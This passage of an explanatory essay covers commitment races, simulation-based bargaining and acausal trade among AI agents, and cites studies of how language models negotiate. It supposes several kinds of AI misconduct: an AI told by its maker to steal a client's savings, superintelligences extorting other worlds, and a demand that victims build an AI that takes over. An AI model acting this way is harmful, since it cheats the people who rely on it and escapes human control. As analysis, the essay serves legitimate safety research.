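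The gap widens if the weak player can use any program that runs in polynomial time, the usual standard for practical computation. In matching pennies, a strong enough computer still wins. It goes through a list of all such programs, assuming its opponent is running the first until it loses a round, then the second, and so on. Eventually it reaches the right one and never loses again. In the prisoner's dilemma, Fortnow and Whang construct a polynomial-time opponent against which no computer program can average more than 2.5, although a strategy that no computer could carry out would average 4.

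These theorems are about how well the strong player can do, so they don't show that the weak player profits. If the lock stays shut, both players may defect for a billion rounds. In some games, more computing power can be an advantage. *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time* (2009) describes a contest to output the larger number, in which payoffs lose value the longer a player computes. This contest has equilibria in which the player with more computing power wins.

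### Paying to simulate an opponent

In a commitment race, the strong player may learn everything it needs about its opponent from a simulation before playing once, whereas in a repeated game it learns by playing. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) analyses games in which one player can give up some utility to find out exactly what the other will do, and then best-responds. The other player doesn't know whether it has been simulated.

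In their main example, simulation helps both players. Alice is deciding whether to let an AI made by a company called Bobble manage her savings of $100,000. If the AI is honest, she and Bobble each gain $25,000, but Bobble could instruct it to take everything. Without simulation, Alice expects Bobble to cheat, so she walks away. If she can simulate the AI for $7,000, there is an equilibrium in which Bobble cheats 7% of the time, and Alice simulates the AI five times in six and otherwise trusts it blindly. On average, she gains $16,250 and Bobble gains $25,000. If simulation cost $1,000, Alice would still simulate five times in six, but Bobble would cheat only 1% of the time.

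Another of their examples comes closer to the dispute between Yudkowsky and Dai. Only player 1 can simulate, and its payoff comes first.

| | Player 2 plays left | Player 2 plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Player 1 plays down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, player 2 always does better by playing left, so player 1 plays down and gets 2. Now suppose player 1 can simulate player 2 without losing any payoff. If player 2 expects this, it also expects player 1 to answer left with down and right with up. Player 2 would then get 1 from playing left and 2 from playing right, so it plays right, and player 1 gets only 1.

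Having more computation available can hurt an agent even if it is free not to use it. Player 1 doesn't have to simulate, and the original outcome is still an equilibrium if it doesn't. But this equilibrium is fragile, because if there is any chance that player 2 will play right by mistake, player 1 does slightly better by simulating than by playing down without simulating. Once player 1 simulates, player 2 prefers to play right on purpose. The danger remains even if simulating reduces player 1's payoff by 0.2. There is then an equilibrium in which player 1 simulates half the time and otherwise plays up, while player 2 plays left one time in ten. Player 1 averages 0.9 in this equilibrium, less than half of what it would get if simulation were impossible.

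The effect of simulation in Chicken depends on what would have happened otherwise. If someone pays a driver to simulate the other, the driver will always do so, and the only remaining equilibrium is the one in which that driver swerves. With the payoffs used here, the driver then gets 2, compared with 7 in the equilibrium that favours it and about 4.7 when both randomise. Kovařík and colleagues point out that simulation can even benefit the simulator in games where the players would otherwise randomise and do worse than by yielding.

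Simulation can also hurt both players. In one example, two people could start a business worth 100 to each, but the second would have to protect the profits with a password. If the first could simulate the second's choice of password, the second would expect a theft and refuse to take part. In zero-sum games, however, being able to simulate never leaves the simulator worse off. Assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory, Kovařík and colleagues prove that no efficient general method can tell whether simulation can improve on the original equilibria for both players. In typical games, though, the equilibria are easy to find when simulation takes few resources.

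One model of simulation assumes that it is perfectly accurate and reveals even the results of random choices. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) considers players whose random choices a simulator can't predict, and describes related models in which spying is imperfect. In games with espionage, a player gives up some of its payoff for a clue about the other's move. In oracle games, giving up more raises the chance of learning the move. Computing power in these models can give a player anything from a vague hint to near certainty.

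### When more computation hurts

Together, these results suggest that extra computing power can hurt an agent that best-responds to its opponent when the opponent knows about the extra power, can't verify that the agent isn't using it, and gains if the agent yields.

Neyman's result shows why the opponent's knowledge matters, though the opponent doesn't need to know much. The human who wrote 9 had only heard that the superintelligence was a good predictor. In *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026) had ten language models with 3 to 70 billion parameters play five games, without telling them which model they faced. In Chicken, Granite 4.1 8B went straight 96% of the time, but its opponents couldn't recognise it and give way. It had the lowest score of the ten, 69.6 out of 100. The smaller and larger models in the same family never went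 straight, and scored 87.5 and 87.3. Across all five games, a model's size was only weakly correlated with its payoff. The experiment didn't test whether a model benefits when others know it to be weak.

An agent that could prove it hadn't looked would escape the trap. In the second simulation game, player 2 would go back to playing left if it could be sure that player 1 had no simulator. An agent might provide this proof by publicly handing the decision to a much weaker program. But the stronger an agent is, the less plausibly it can claim not to know. *Computational Extensive-Form Games* (2015) considers a player who sends its choice in encrypted form instead of in a sealed envelope. The message reveals nothing to an opponent with ordinary computing power, but an opponent with unlimited power can work out the choice because only one choice matches the message. In the demand game, an encrypted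 demand for $9 would be no threat to an ordinary B. If B became powerful enough to decrypt it, and A knew this, the same message would work as a public commitment.

Whether being easy to lead is a weakness depends on the opponent's incentives. A player that always simulates its opponent and best-responds lets the opponent choose any outcome in which the player is best-responding. Bobble's best choice is to be honest, which suits Alice, but in Chicken the other driver's best choice is to go straight, so the player that simulates swerves.

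All of this assumes that the agent best-responds to whatever it finds. Kovařík and colleagues build this assumption into their model and say it limits how widely their results apply. An agent that refuses greedy demands with some probability can simulate as much as it likes, provided others know its policy and want to avoid a failed deal. So Yudkowsky may be right about agents that reason as he recommends, while Dai may be right about agents that take the best deal still on offer.

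### What more computation buys

An agent that can predict what its opponents will do may lose to real commitments but gain against bluffs. Suppose that 90% of the players who announce a demand for $9 mean it, and the other 10% will settle for $5. An agent that can't tell them apart does best by always demanding $1, and earns $1. An agent that can tell them apart demands $1 against the first kind and $5 against the second, and earns $1.40 on average. This gain would shrink if bluffers knew about the agent's ability and turned their bluffs into real commitments.

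Thinking longer also helps an agent choose its own commitments. For example, two AIs that went to war over slightly different definitions of bullying could have avoided the war by first working out which other definitions they were likely to encounter.

In a later discussion, Kokotajlo described another use for computing power. Suppose an agent has a rule against being exploited and a test for what counts as exploitation. An opponent that can simulate the agent could search a huge number of possible demands for one that exploits the agent but passes the test. Kokotajlo thought that an agent facing a far more intelligent opponent, or one able to search like this, would probably be in trouble anyway. As a partial defence, he suggested that the agent treat anything found by such a search as exploitation. It would then be vulnerable mainly to opponents whose simulations it didn't know about.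 Such a search reverses the stupid winner paradox, since the stronger player's simulations give it the advantage over the weaker player's commitment.

More capable agents may also need their opponents less. In the demand game, a player that refuses $1 gets nothing. If the stronger player could instead make $4 on its own when the deal failed, it would refuse any demand above $6, however firmly the weaker player had committed to it. If it could make more than $5 on its own, it would do better than an equal split whatever the other player did. An agent may therefore gain more from computing power that it can turn into science, weapons or money than it loses in bargaining position.

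Experiments with current language models give some support to this. Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran more than 5,000 negotiation games with over 30 models in *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*. More capable models increased the total gains but also took more from weaker opponents, and the shift from fair to exploitative play occurred within the range of current leading models. Differences in ability mattered less in treaty negotiations than in dividing items or setting a shared budget. These results concern negotiating skill, though, so a weak model that could visibly bind itself beforehand might do better.

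### When everyone becomes more capable

An advantage over a weaker opponent disappears if the opponent improves as well, as in Soto's comparison of bargaining to playing Go against a copy of oneself. Soto allowed for an exception if Go has a winning strategy that a real computer could follow, because further intelligence on the other side stops mattering once a player has found it. The same might be true of bargaining if there were a procedure that no agent, however clever, could gain by abandoning. Yudkowsky expects superintelligences to find such a procedure, while Soto doubts that they would all adopt the same one.

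The evidence from language models is mixed. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), models with private information bargained over supply contracts. The most advanced models captured 98.9% of the possible joint gains, compared with 96.4% for mid-range models and 91.0% for the weakest, which suggests that ability has so far made agreement easier. But the models took an average of 2.98 rounds to agree, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical benchmark, and they lost about a third of the possible gains when delay was costly.

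Zhang and colleagues found that joint gains and exploitation increased together, much as Soto would expect if agents get better both at coordinating and at taking a little more for themselves. They also varied how much a model could reason before it acted, which is closer to what theorists mean by thinking longer in logical time. More reasoning didn't reliably improve bargaining results.

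## Whether the race carries over to bargaining across worlds

The agents in most of these examples act in the same world, but some theorists also worry about agents that could never meet. In acausal bargaining, agents that cannot interact and know each other only by reasoning or simulation reach terms or impose them on each other. They might live too far apart for any signal to pass between them, or in different universes, if there is more than one. Kokotajlo called acausal bargaining a particularly important example of a dangerous commitment race, and he thought commitment races were more likely to be a serious problem if it is real.

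### A trade between agents that never meet

LessWrong's reference article *Acausal Trade* describes two agents that each gain by predicting what the other wants and doing it. In its simplest example, agent T cares mainly about having time, and agent S mainly about having space. T may find itself in a universe with plenty of space but little time, where it can achieve little for itself but a lot for S. S may be in the opposite position. Both would do better if each ran the other's program in its own universe.

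As a made-up example, suppose each universe is worth 1 to the agent that lives there and 10 to the other agent. T's payoff comes first.

| | S helps T | S helps itself |
|---|---|---|
| **T helps S** | 10, 10 | 0, 11 |
| **T helps itself** | 11, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever S does, T gets 1 more by keeping its universe for itself, and it will never see what S did. T can't rely on reputation, retaliation or outside enforcement either. But if S predicts T well and helps only when it expects T to help in return, T gets 10 by helping and 1 by not helping. Planning to back out at the last moment doesn't help T, because a good predictor foresees that too.

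T may not know that S exists, so it has to judge from general considerations how likely an agent with S's goals is. *Acausal Trade* suggests that T could do favours for several possible partners, putting more effort into the more likely ones.

A race can start only if the agents have terms to dispute. Suppose T can divide its universe and commits to giving S just over a tenth of it in return for all of S's. T then gets about 10.9. S gets slightly more than the 1 it would have had without a deal, so a best-responding S agrees. If S has made the same commitment with the roles reversed, the deal fails and each gets 1.

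T risks 9 to gain 0.9 compared with a full exchange, so greed is worthwhile only if T is more than about 91% sure that S will yield. In the demand game, giving up a certain $5 to try for $9 is worthwhile once the chance of success exceeds about 56%. So agents that want very different things may be less tempted to race than agents dividing something both want.

### Cooperation between agents that reason alike

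Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* describes a kind of cooperation that doesn't require an agent to predict any particular partner. The paper starts from a game devised by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people each receive a letter and answer C or D without consulting one another. Answering C gives $2 to each of the other 19 people, while answering D gives $5 to the person answering. D pays more whatever the others do, but each person gets $5 if everyone answers D and $38 if everyone answers C.

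In one version, the letter adds that the players all think similarly about problems like this. A player who believes this can expect more of the others to answer C if they answer C themselves. Answering C makes up for the lost $5 if it raises the expected number of others answering C by more than 2.5, or about 13 percentage points per person. Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality.

Oesterheld applies this reasoning to a multiverse, meaning any universe or set of universes large enough to contain many civilisations. An agent might care only about reducing suffering but live where little suffering remains. It could achieve either 1 more unit of its own goal or 100 units for agents elsewhere that care about things like art and science. If it chooses the 100, it has evidence that agents who reason as it does, but have other goals, will help reduce suffering where they live.

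Oesterheld distinguishes superrational cooperation from what people usually call "acausal trade", in which the agents may be quite different but each has a model of the other, perhaps its source code. Agents in an acausal trade therefore face the regress of mutual prediction that the FairBots escape. Superrational agents avoid it because they already know that their decisions are correlated. They also don't need the agents they help to help them in return, since an agent's choice is evidence about the choices of others who can help it.

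The commitment race is much weaker between agents that reason alike, because an agent that decides to grab the larger share has evidence that its counterpart is doing the same. In the earlier model, where each player commits to $9 or waits, suppose each expects the other to make the same choice with probability *c*. Committing pays 9(1 − *c*) and waiting pays 5*c* + (1 − *c*), so waiting is better once *c* exceeds 8/13, or about 62%.

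Oesterheld recommends that all superrational agents pursue the same weighted sum of everyone's goals. They could compete over the weights, but an agent that chose weights favouring its own goals should expect similar agents elsewhere to favour their own.

Information about the other players can destroy this kind of cooperation. In one of Oesterheld's variations on the game, a postal worker who predicts the players almost perfectly tells each of them that nearly all the others will answer D. A player's own answer is then no longer useful evidence about theirs, so nearly everyone answers D. The players could have avoided this by resolving to answer C before they heard the prediction. As in a commitment race, they have a reason to settle their policy before learning what others will do, but here they all gain if they all commit early.

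Oesterheld thinks this reasoning has few implications for dealings on Earth, where people usually have better evidence about one another than their own choices provide. It also gives little protection against an agent that reasons completely differently. One commenter on LessWrong suggested an intermediate approach in which two different agents consult the same simple idea, such as a rule for dividing gains, and let it govern some of their actions. Each agent then needs to understand only the idea, which may be far simpler than the other agent. But they have to pick the same idea, and Kokotajlo's two AIs went to war because they picked different ones.

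### Why the race could be worse

Safeguards such as the Boomerang protocol's waiting period rely on a shared clock, which two drivers on a road have. Agents in different universes may have no common time that determines which of them acted first, and they have no registry to consult. The only remaining order is that of their reasoning, which may not put either agent first.

Kokotajlo was more concerned about how much the agents could see. Many others might be observing an agent's thoughts and acting on them. At a negotiating table, an agent can pretend to be more stubborn than it is, but if others can inspect its reasoning, it has to make a real commitment to get the benefit of one. The longer it thinks first, the more likely it is to learn of someone else's commitment. Kokotajlo therefore expected constant pressure to commit quickly.

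A commenter doubted that a superintelligence would fall into this trap. The commenter had assumed that the first rule of acausal trade was to build an enormous mind and think carefully before simulating anyone. Kokotajlo thought this might be a good rule, but saw no guarantee that every AI that people build would follow it. He added that thinking about acausal trade is in some sense already taking part in it. While A works out how to respond to a demand for $9, B may be simulating A's deliberations and choosing its demand based on them, so A can't plan in private before it starts to bargain.

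This transparency also helps agents that refuse greedy demands. Yudkowsky's policy works best when others can see it, and an agent that many others can inspect has something like a reputation, because they can all see whether it would yield. Real commitments, whether greedy or fair, are therefore more effective when agents can't bluff. Two such commitments can still clash, and to soften the clash with a safe Pareto improvement, the agents would have to verify each other's acceptance by reasoning alone.

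Kokotajlo worried that an AI with good values could end up in fights with other value systems across the multiverse, and that people would then wish they had built an AI that only wanted paperclips. An agent in another universe can only carry out threats there, so it has to threaten something its victim cares about wherever it happens. An AI that wants to prevent suffering everywhere is exposed to such threats, unlike one that cares only about its own surroundings. Oesterheld notes that we likewise can't benefit agents that don't care about our part of the multiverse.

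Power offers less protection across worlds than at close range. Another commenter argued that raw power, including intelligence, usually matters more than skill at blackmail, because a threat can't influence a victim by more than the harm it would do. The commenter expected blackmail among superintelligences to matter mainly in trade between universes, but was sceptical that such trade is real. Kokotajlo agreed that one AI might become so dominant on Earth that bargaining hardly mattered here, but it would still have to worry about agents elsewhere, which it couldn't disarm.

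### Closing the channel

Across worlds, an agent can learn of another's commitments only by simulating the other or reasoning about it. The commenter who proposed the blindfold for drivers in Chicken concluded that either player could cut off this source of information by choosing not to simulate the other. The game would then take place only if both players expected, on their prior beliefs, to gain from it.

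Kokotajlo replied that if A doesn't simulate B, A can't see B, but B can still see A. He considered B's view of A the more relevant of the two, because it determines whether B learns of A's commitments. A's refusal to look is also a kind of commitment, as with the blindfold.

However, if A fears extortion, being able to avoid looking at B matters a great deal. If B sees that A will never learn of its threats, B has nothing to gain by threatening A in particular. A is less safe from an agent that, before considering A at all, committed to punishing everyone who doesn't comply. By not looking, A avoids giving in to such an agent but doesn't avoid the punishment. A may also guess that such agents exist without simulating any of them, just as the human who wrote 9 guessed how a superintelligence would respond, so A would have to avoid acting on such guesses as well.

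If both agents close the channel, the result depends on whether they share a world. Two blindfolded drivers can still crash. But if T and S ignore each other, each gets 1, the same as if the other didn't exist. They lose the gains from trade, and they suffer further harm only if one of them has committed to causing it. Armstrong (2019), in *“Fully” acausal trade*, draws a similar distinction between playing the prisoner's dilemma against a copy in the next room and against a copy in the next universe. The player will interact with the first copy after both have decided, but never with the second. Armstrong found that a simple method for breaking acausal trade worked on the copy in the next universe but not on the one in the next room. This is some reason to think agents can opt out more easily when they are in different worlds.

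### Doubts that such bargaining happens

A commenter on *Who's afraid of acausal trades* (2026) objected that in an ordinary trade, one party's action causes the other to act in return, which can't happen across worlds. An agent that follows causal decision theory would agree and give S nothing, because a gift can't change what S does in another universe.

For the same reason, it would ignore threats from another world. This partly answers the worry that best-responders would be easy to exploit, because many of the agents that yield most readily to a commitment made in their own world would not yield to one made in another. A might still respond to B's threats if it suspects that it is a simulation run by B, because its choice could then affect B's universe.

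No experiment can settle who is right. Oesterheld acknowledges that if someone gains by cooperating with an exact copy, a causal decision theorist can say that the copy would have cooperated anyway. Most people don't seem to reason superrationally. When Hofstadter tried a version of his game on friends and colleagues, 14 defected and six cooperated. Oesterheld thinks, based on their explanations, that the six cooperated for other reasons. One, for example, didn't want to go on record in an international journal as a defector.

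Agents would also need to know something about their counterparts. Oesterheld gives several reasons to believe other civilisations exist, including a 2003 article in which the physicist Max Tegmark called a spatially infinite universe the simplest and most popular cosmological model. But an agent that receives no information from another universe can work out only in general terms what that universe's inhabitants might want. For every agent that would reward some action, there might be another that would punish it. The discussion of *Who's afraid of acausal trades* compares this to a flaw in Pascal's wager, which weighs belief in one god against atheism and ignores rival gods.

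This objection is weaker against cooperation between similar agents. One commenter on *ECL potential objections and FAQ* (ECL, or evidential cooperation in large worlds, is a later name for the cooperation Oesterheld describes) denied that such cooperation is a gamble on a tiny chance. If a million agents reason alike, and each takes an action with an independent one in a thousand chance of doing any good, about a thousand of them will succeed. The commenter allowed that similar agents may also make the same mistakes, so their outcomes may not be independent. In a commitment race, though, A would need to know whether one particular stranger has committed to $9, and large numbers don't help it work that out.

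### How the incentive depends on which agents exist

If agents do bargain in this way, whether an agent gains by committing early depends on whom it expects to deal with. The figures in this illustration are invented, since nobody knows the real ones. In a population of agents that play the demand game, let *r* be the share committed to demanding $9, *s* the share of best-responders and *f* the share that insist on $5. The shares add up to 1, and two best-responders split the $10 equally. An agent has to choose how to play without knowing which type it will face.

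If it commits to $9, it gets $9 from best-responders and nothing from the others, so its expected payoff is 9*s*. If it best-responds, it gets $1 when it meets an agent committed to $9 and $5 otherwise, so it expects *r* + 5*s* + 5*f*. Committing is therefore better only if:

9*s* > *r* + 5*s* + 5*f*

Subtracting 5*s* from both sides gives 4*s* > *r* + 5*f*. In the first case below, 4*s* is 2.8 and *r* + 5*f* is 1.1, so committing is better. In the second, 4*s* is 2.0 and *r* + 5*f* is 2.1, so it isn't.

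| Committed to $9 (*r*) | Best-responders (*s*) | Insist on $5 (*f*) | Payoff from committing | Payoff from best-responding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | $6.30 | $4.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | $4.50 | $4.60 |

With *r* fixed at 0.1, committing is worthwhile only if more than about 51% of the population are best-responders. Agents that refuse to take part in any such bargain don't affect the comparison, because nobody gets anything from them.

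This fits Kokotajlo's claim that the incentive reverses when many agents have defences against exploitation. He expects such defences to be common because evolution or learning will have given most agents some resistance to exploitation, and agents will rarely start out as pure best-responders unless someone designs them that way. He also argues that once an agent understands commitment races, it has a reason to stop being a best-responder.

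In the illustration, though, an agent that insists on $5 expects 5*s* + 5*f*, or $4.50 in both cases. This is 10 cents less than a best-responder gets, because the agent turns down the $1 that greedy agents leave. If others can't tell the two types apart, each agent does slightly better by best-responding and relying on others to deter greed. If enough agents did this, committing to $9 would be profitable again.

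The incentives change if greedy agents can recognise whom they are facing and ask for only $5 from those that insist on it. An agent that insists then always gets $5, but its insistence no longer protects anyone else. In the second case, a greedy agent expects 9*s* + 5*f*, or $6.50, compared with the $4.60 it would get by best-responding. This version seems closer to the situation of agents in different worlds, if they can really inspect one another's reasoning. It gives best-responders a reason to change, as Kokotajlo expects, but greedy agents can still exploit those that don't.

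### Would many civilisations give in?

Dai thought there might be many of these. If AIs inherit their bargaining habits from the people who build them, and humans are fairly typical, large parts of an acausal economy could be as incompetent as humans. Dai's examples included people who fear punishment in hell, film heroes who give in to threats and governments that negotiate with terrorists. Dai imagined that superintelligences built by especially clever, wise or lucky civilisations would form a top tier, cooperating with one another and exploiting everyone else they could.

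Kokotajlo compared this to human societies in which the most capable people form an elite and exploit the rest, which he thought was typically not that bad. Most people would probably pay a ransom for a kidnapped relative, yet kidnapping is rare in most countries because governments suppress it. Governments also threaten people, for example with prison for not paying taxes, but these threats are much more benign.

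Dai replied that today's exploiters have to keep their victims alive to work, avoid making them so unhappy that they rebel, and pay for surveillance. An exploiter in another universe could avoid all this by demanding that its victims build an AI with the exploiter's goals and let it take over. Kokotajlo agreed that there were many such differences and said he was keen to study them.

Kokotajlo's comparison seems weak here, because no government could police agents that can't interact. But Dai's examples don't establish how many civilisations would give in, because they mostly concern threats that people have heard from other people. To obey an exploiter in another universe, a civilisation would have to work out for itself that the exploiter exists and what it wants, and then believe that complying makes a difference. Dai also cited the popularity of taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem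 as a sign of human incompetence, but anyone who consistently applied the usual argument for taking both would ignore a threat from another universe.

In the same discussion, DiGiovanni expected that commitments to harm anyone who refuses would be rare overall, since an agent would probably need extreme values and little to lose before it made one. But DiGiovanni noted that nobody knows what misaligned AIs might prefer. Dai and Kokotajlo worried that future threats may be so unlike those in human history that people would handle them even worse than they handle today's.

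They drew different conclusions about the outcome. Kokotajlo expected AIs to handle these problems much better than people by default, but still considered the risk unacceptably high. Dai saw two ways to improve the odds. People with better intuitions about such cases could influence how AIs learn to reason, or researchers could understand philosophical reasoning well enough for AIs to improve on human judgement.

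### Language models that reason about copies and strangers

Researchers have begun to study how current AI models behave in such situations. *Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings* (Chan 2025) considers AIs whose interests partly conflict and which influence one another without communication or any other causal contact. A commenter on a different post thought that post had shown superrational tendencies in language models, mainly in OpenAI's GPT-5. Such tendencies seem to help some recent models avoid defecting against identical copies. But the commenter argued that cooperation between different models would also require other abilities, possibly quite advanced ones. A model that just assumes others reason as it does may cooperate and be exploited, and the commenter saw some evidence that GPT-5 is vulnerable to this.

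Other results suggest that models do not usually cooperate in this way. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that recent models consistently defected in social dilemmas played only once, whether or not they reasoned before answering. What a model believes about its opponent may explain much of the difference. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (2026) analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven leading models. The models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as with a correlated copy of themselves. Their cooperation therefore depended on the correlation, as Oesterheld's argument requires, and not on whether the opponent was the same model.

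The same study forecast each model's choices from its behavior in only five to ten scenarios. The forecasts explained about half of the variation on average, and 70% in the best case. Such forecasts could help an agent guess whether a stranger will cooperate, but they fall far short of the near-perfect prediction in most thought experiments about acausal trade. Instructions to be "rational" also had opposite effects on different families of models, so an agent that assumed every model understood rationality the same way would make mistakes.

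Training can also change which decision theory a model favours. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (2026) reports that after reinforcement learning (training by reward) in prisoner's dilemmas against a copy of itself, the model Kimi K2.6 was 3.4 times as likely to call causal decision theory correct. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose functional decision theory 100 times out of 100. A model may not act on the view it states, but if Kimi did act on causal decision theory, it would become harder to threaten from another universe but still be likely to yield to a commitment it had seen in its own.
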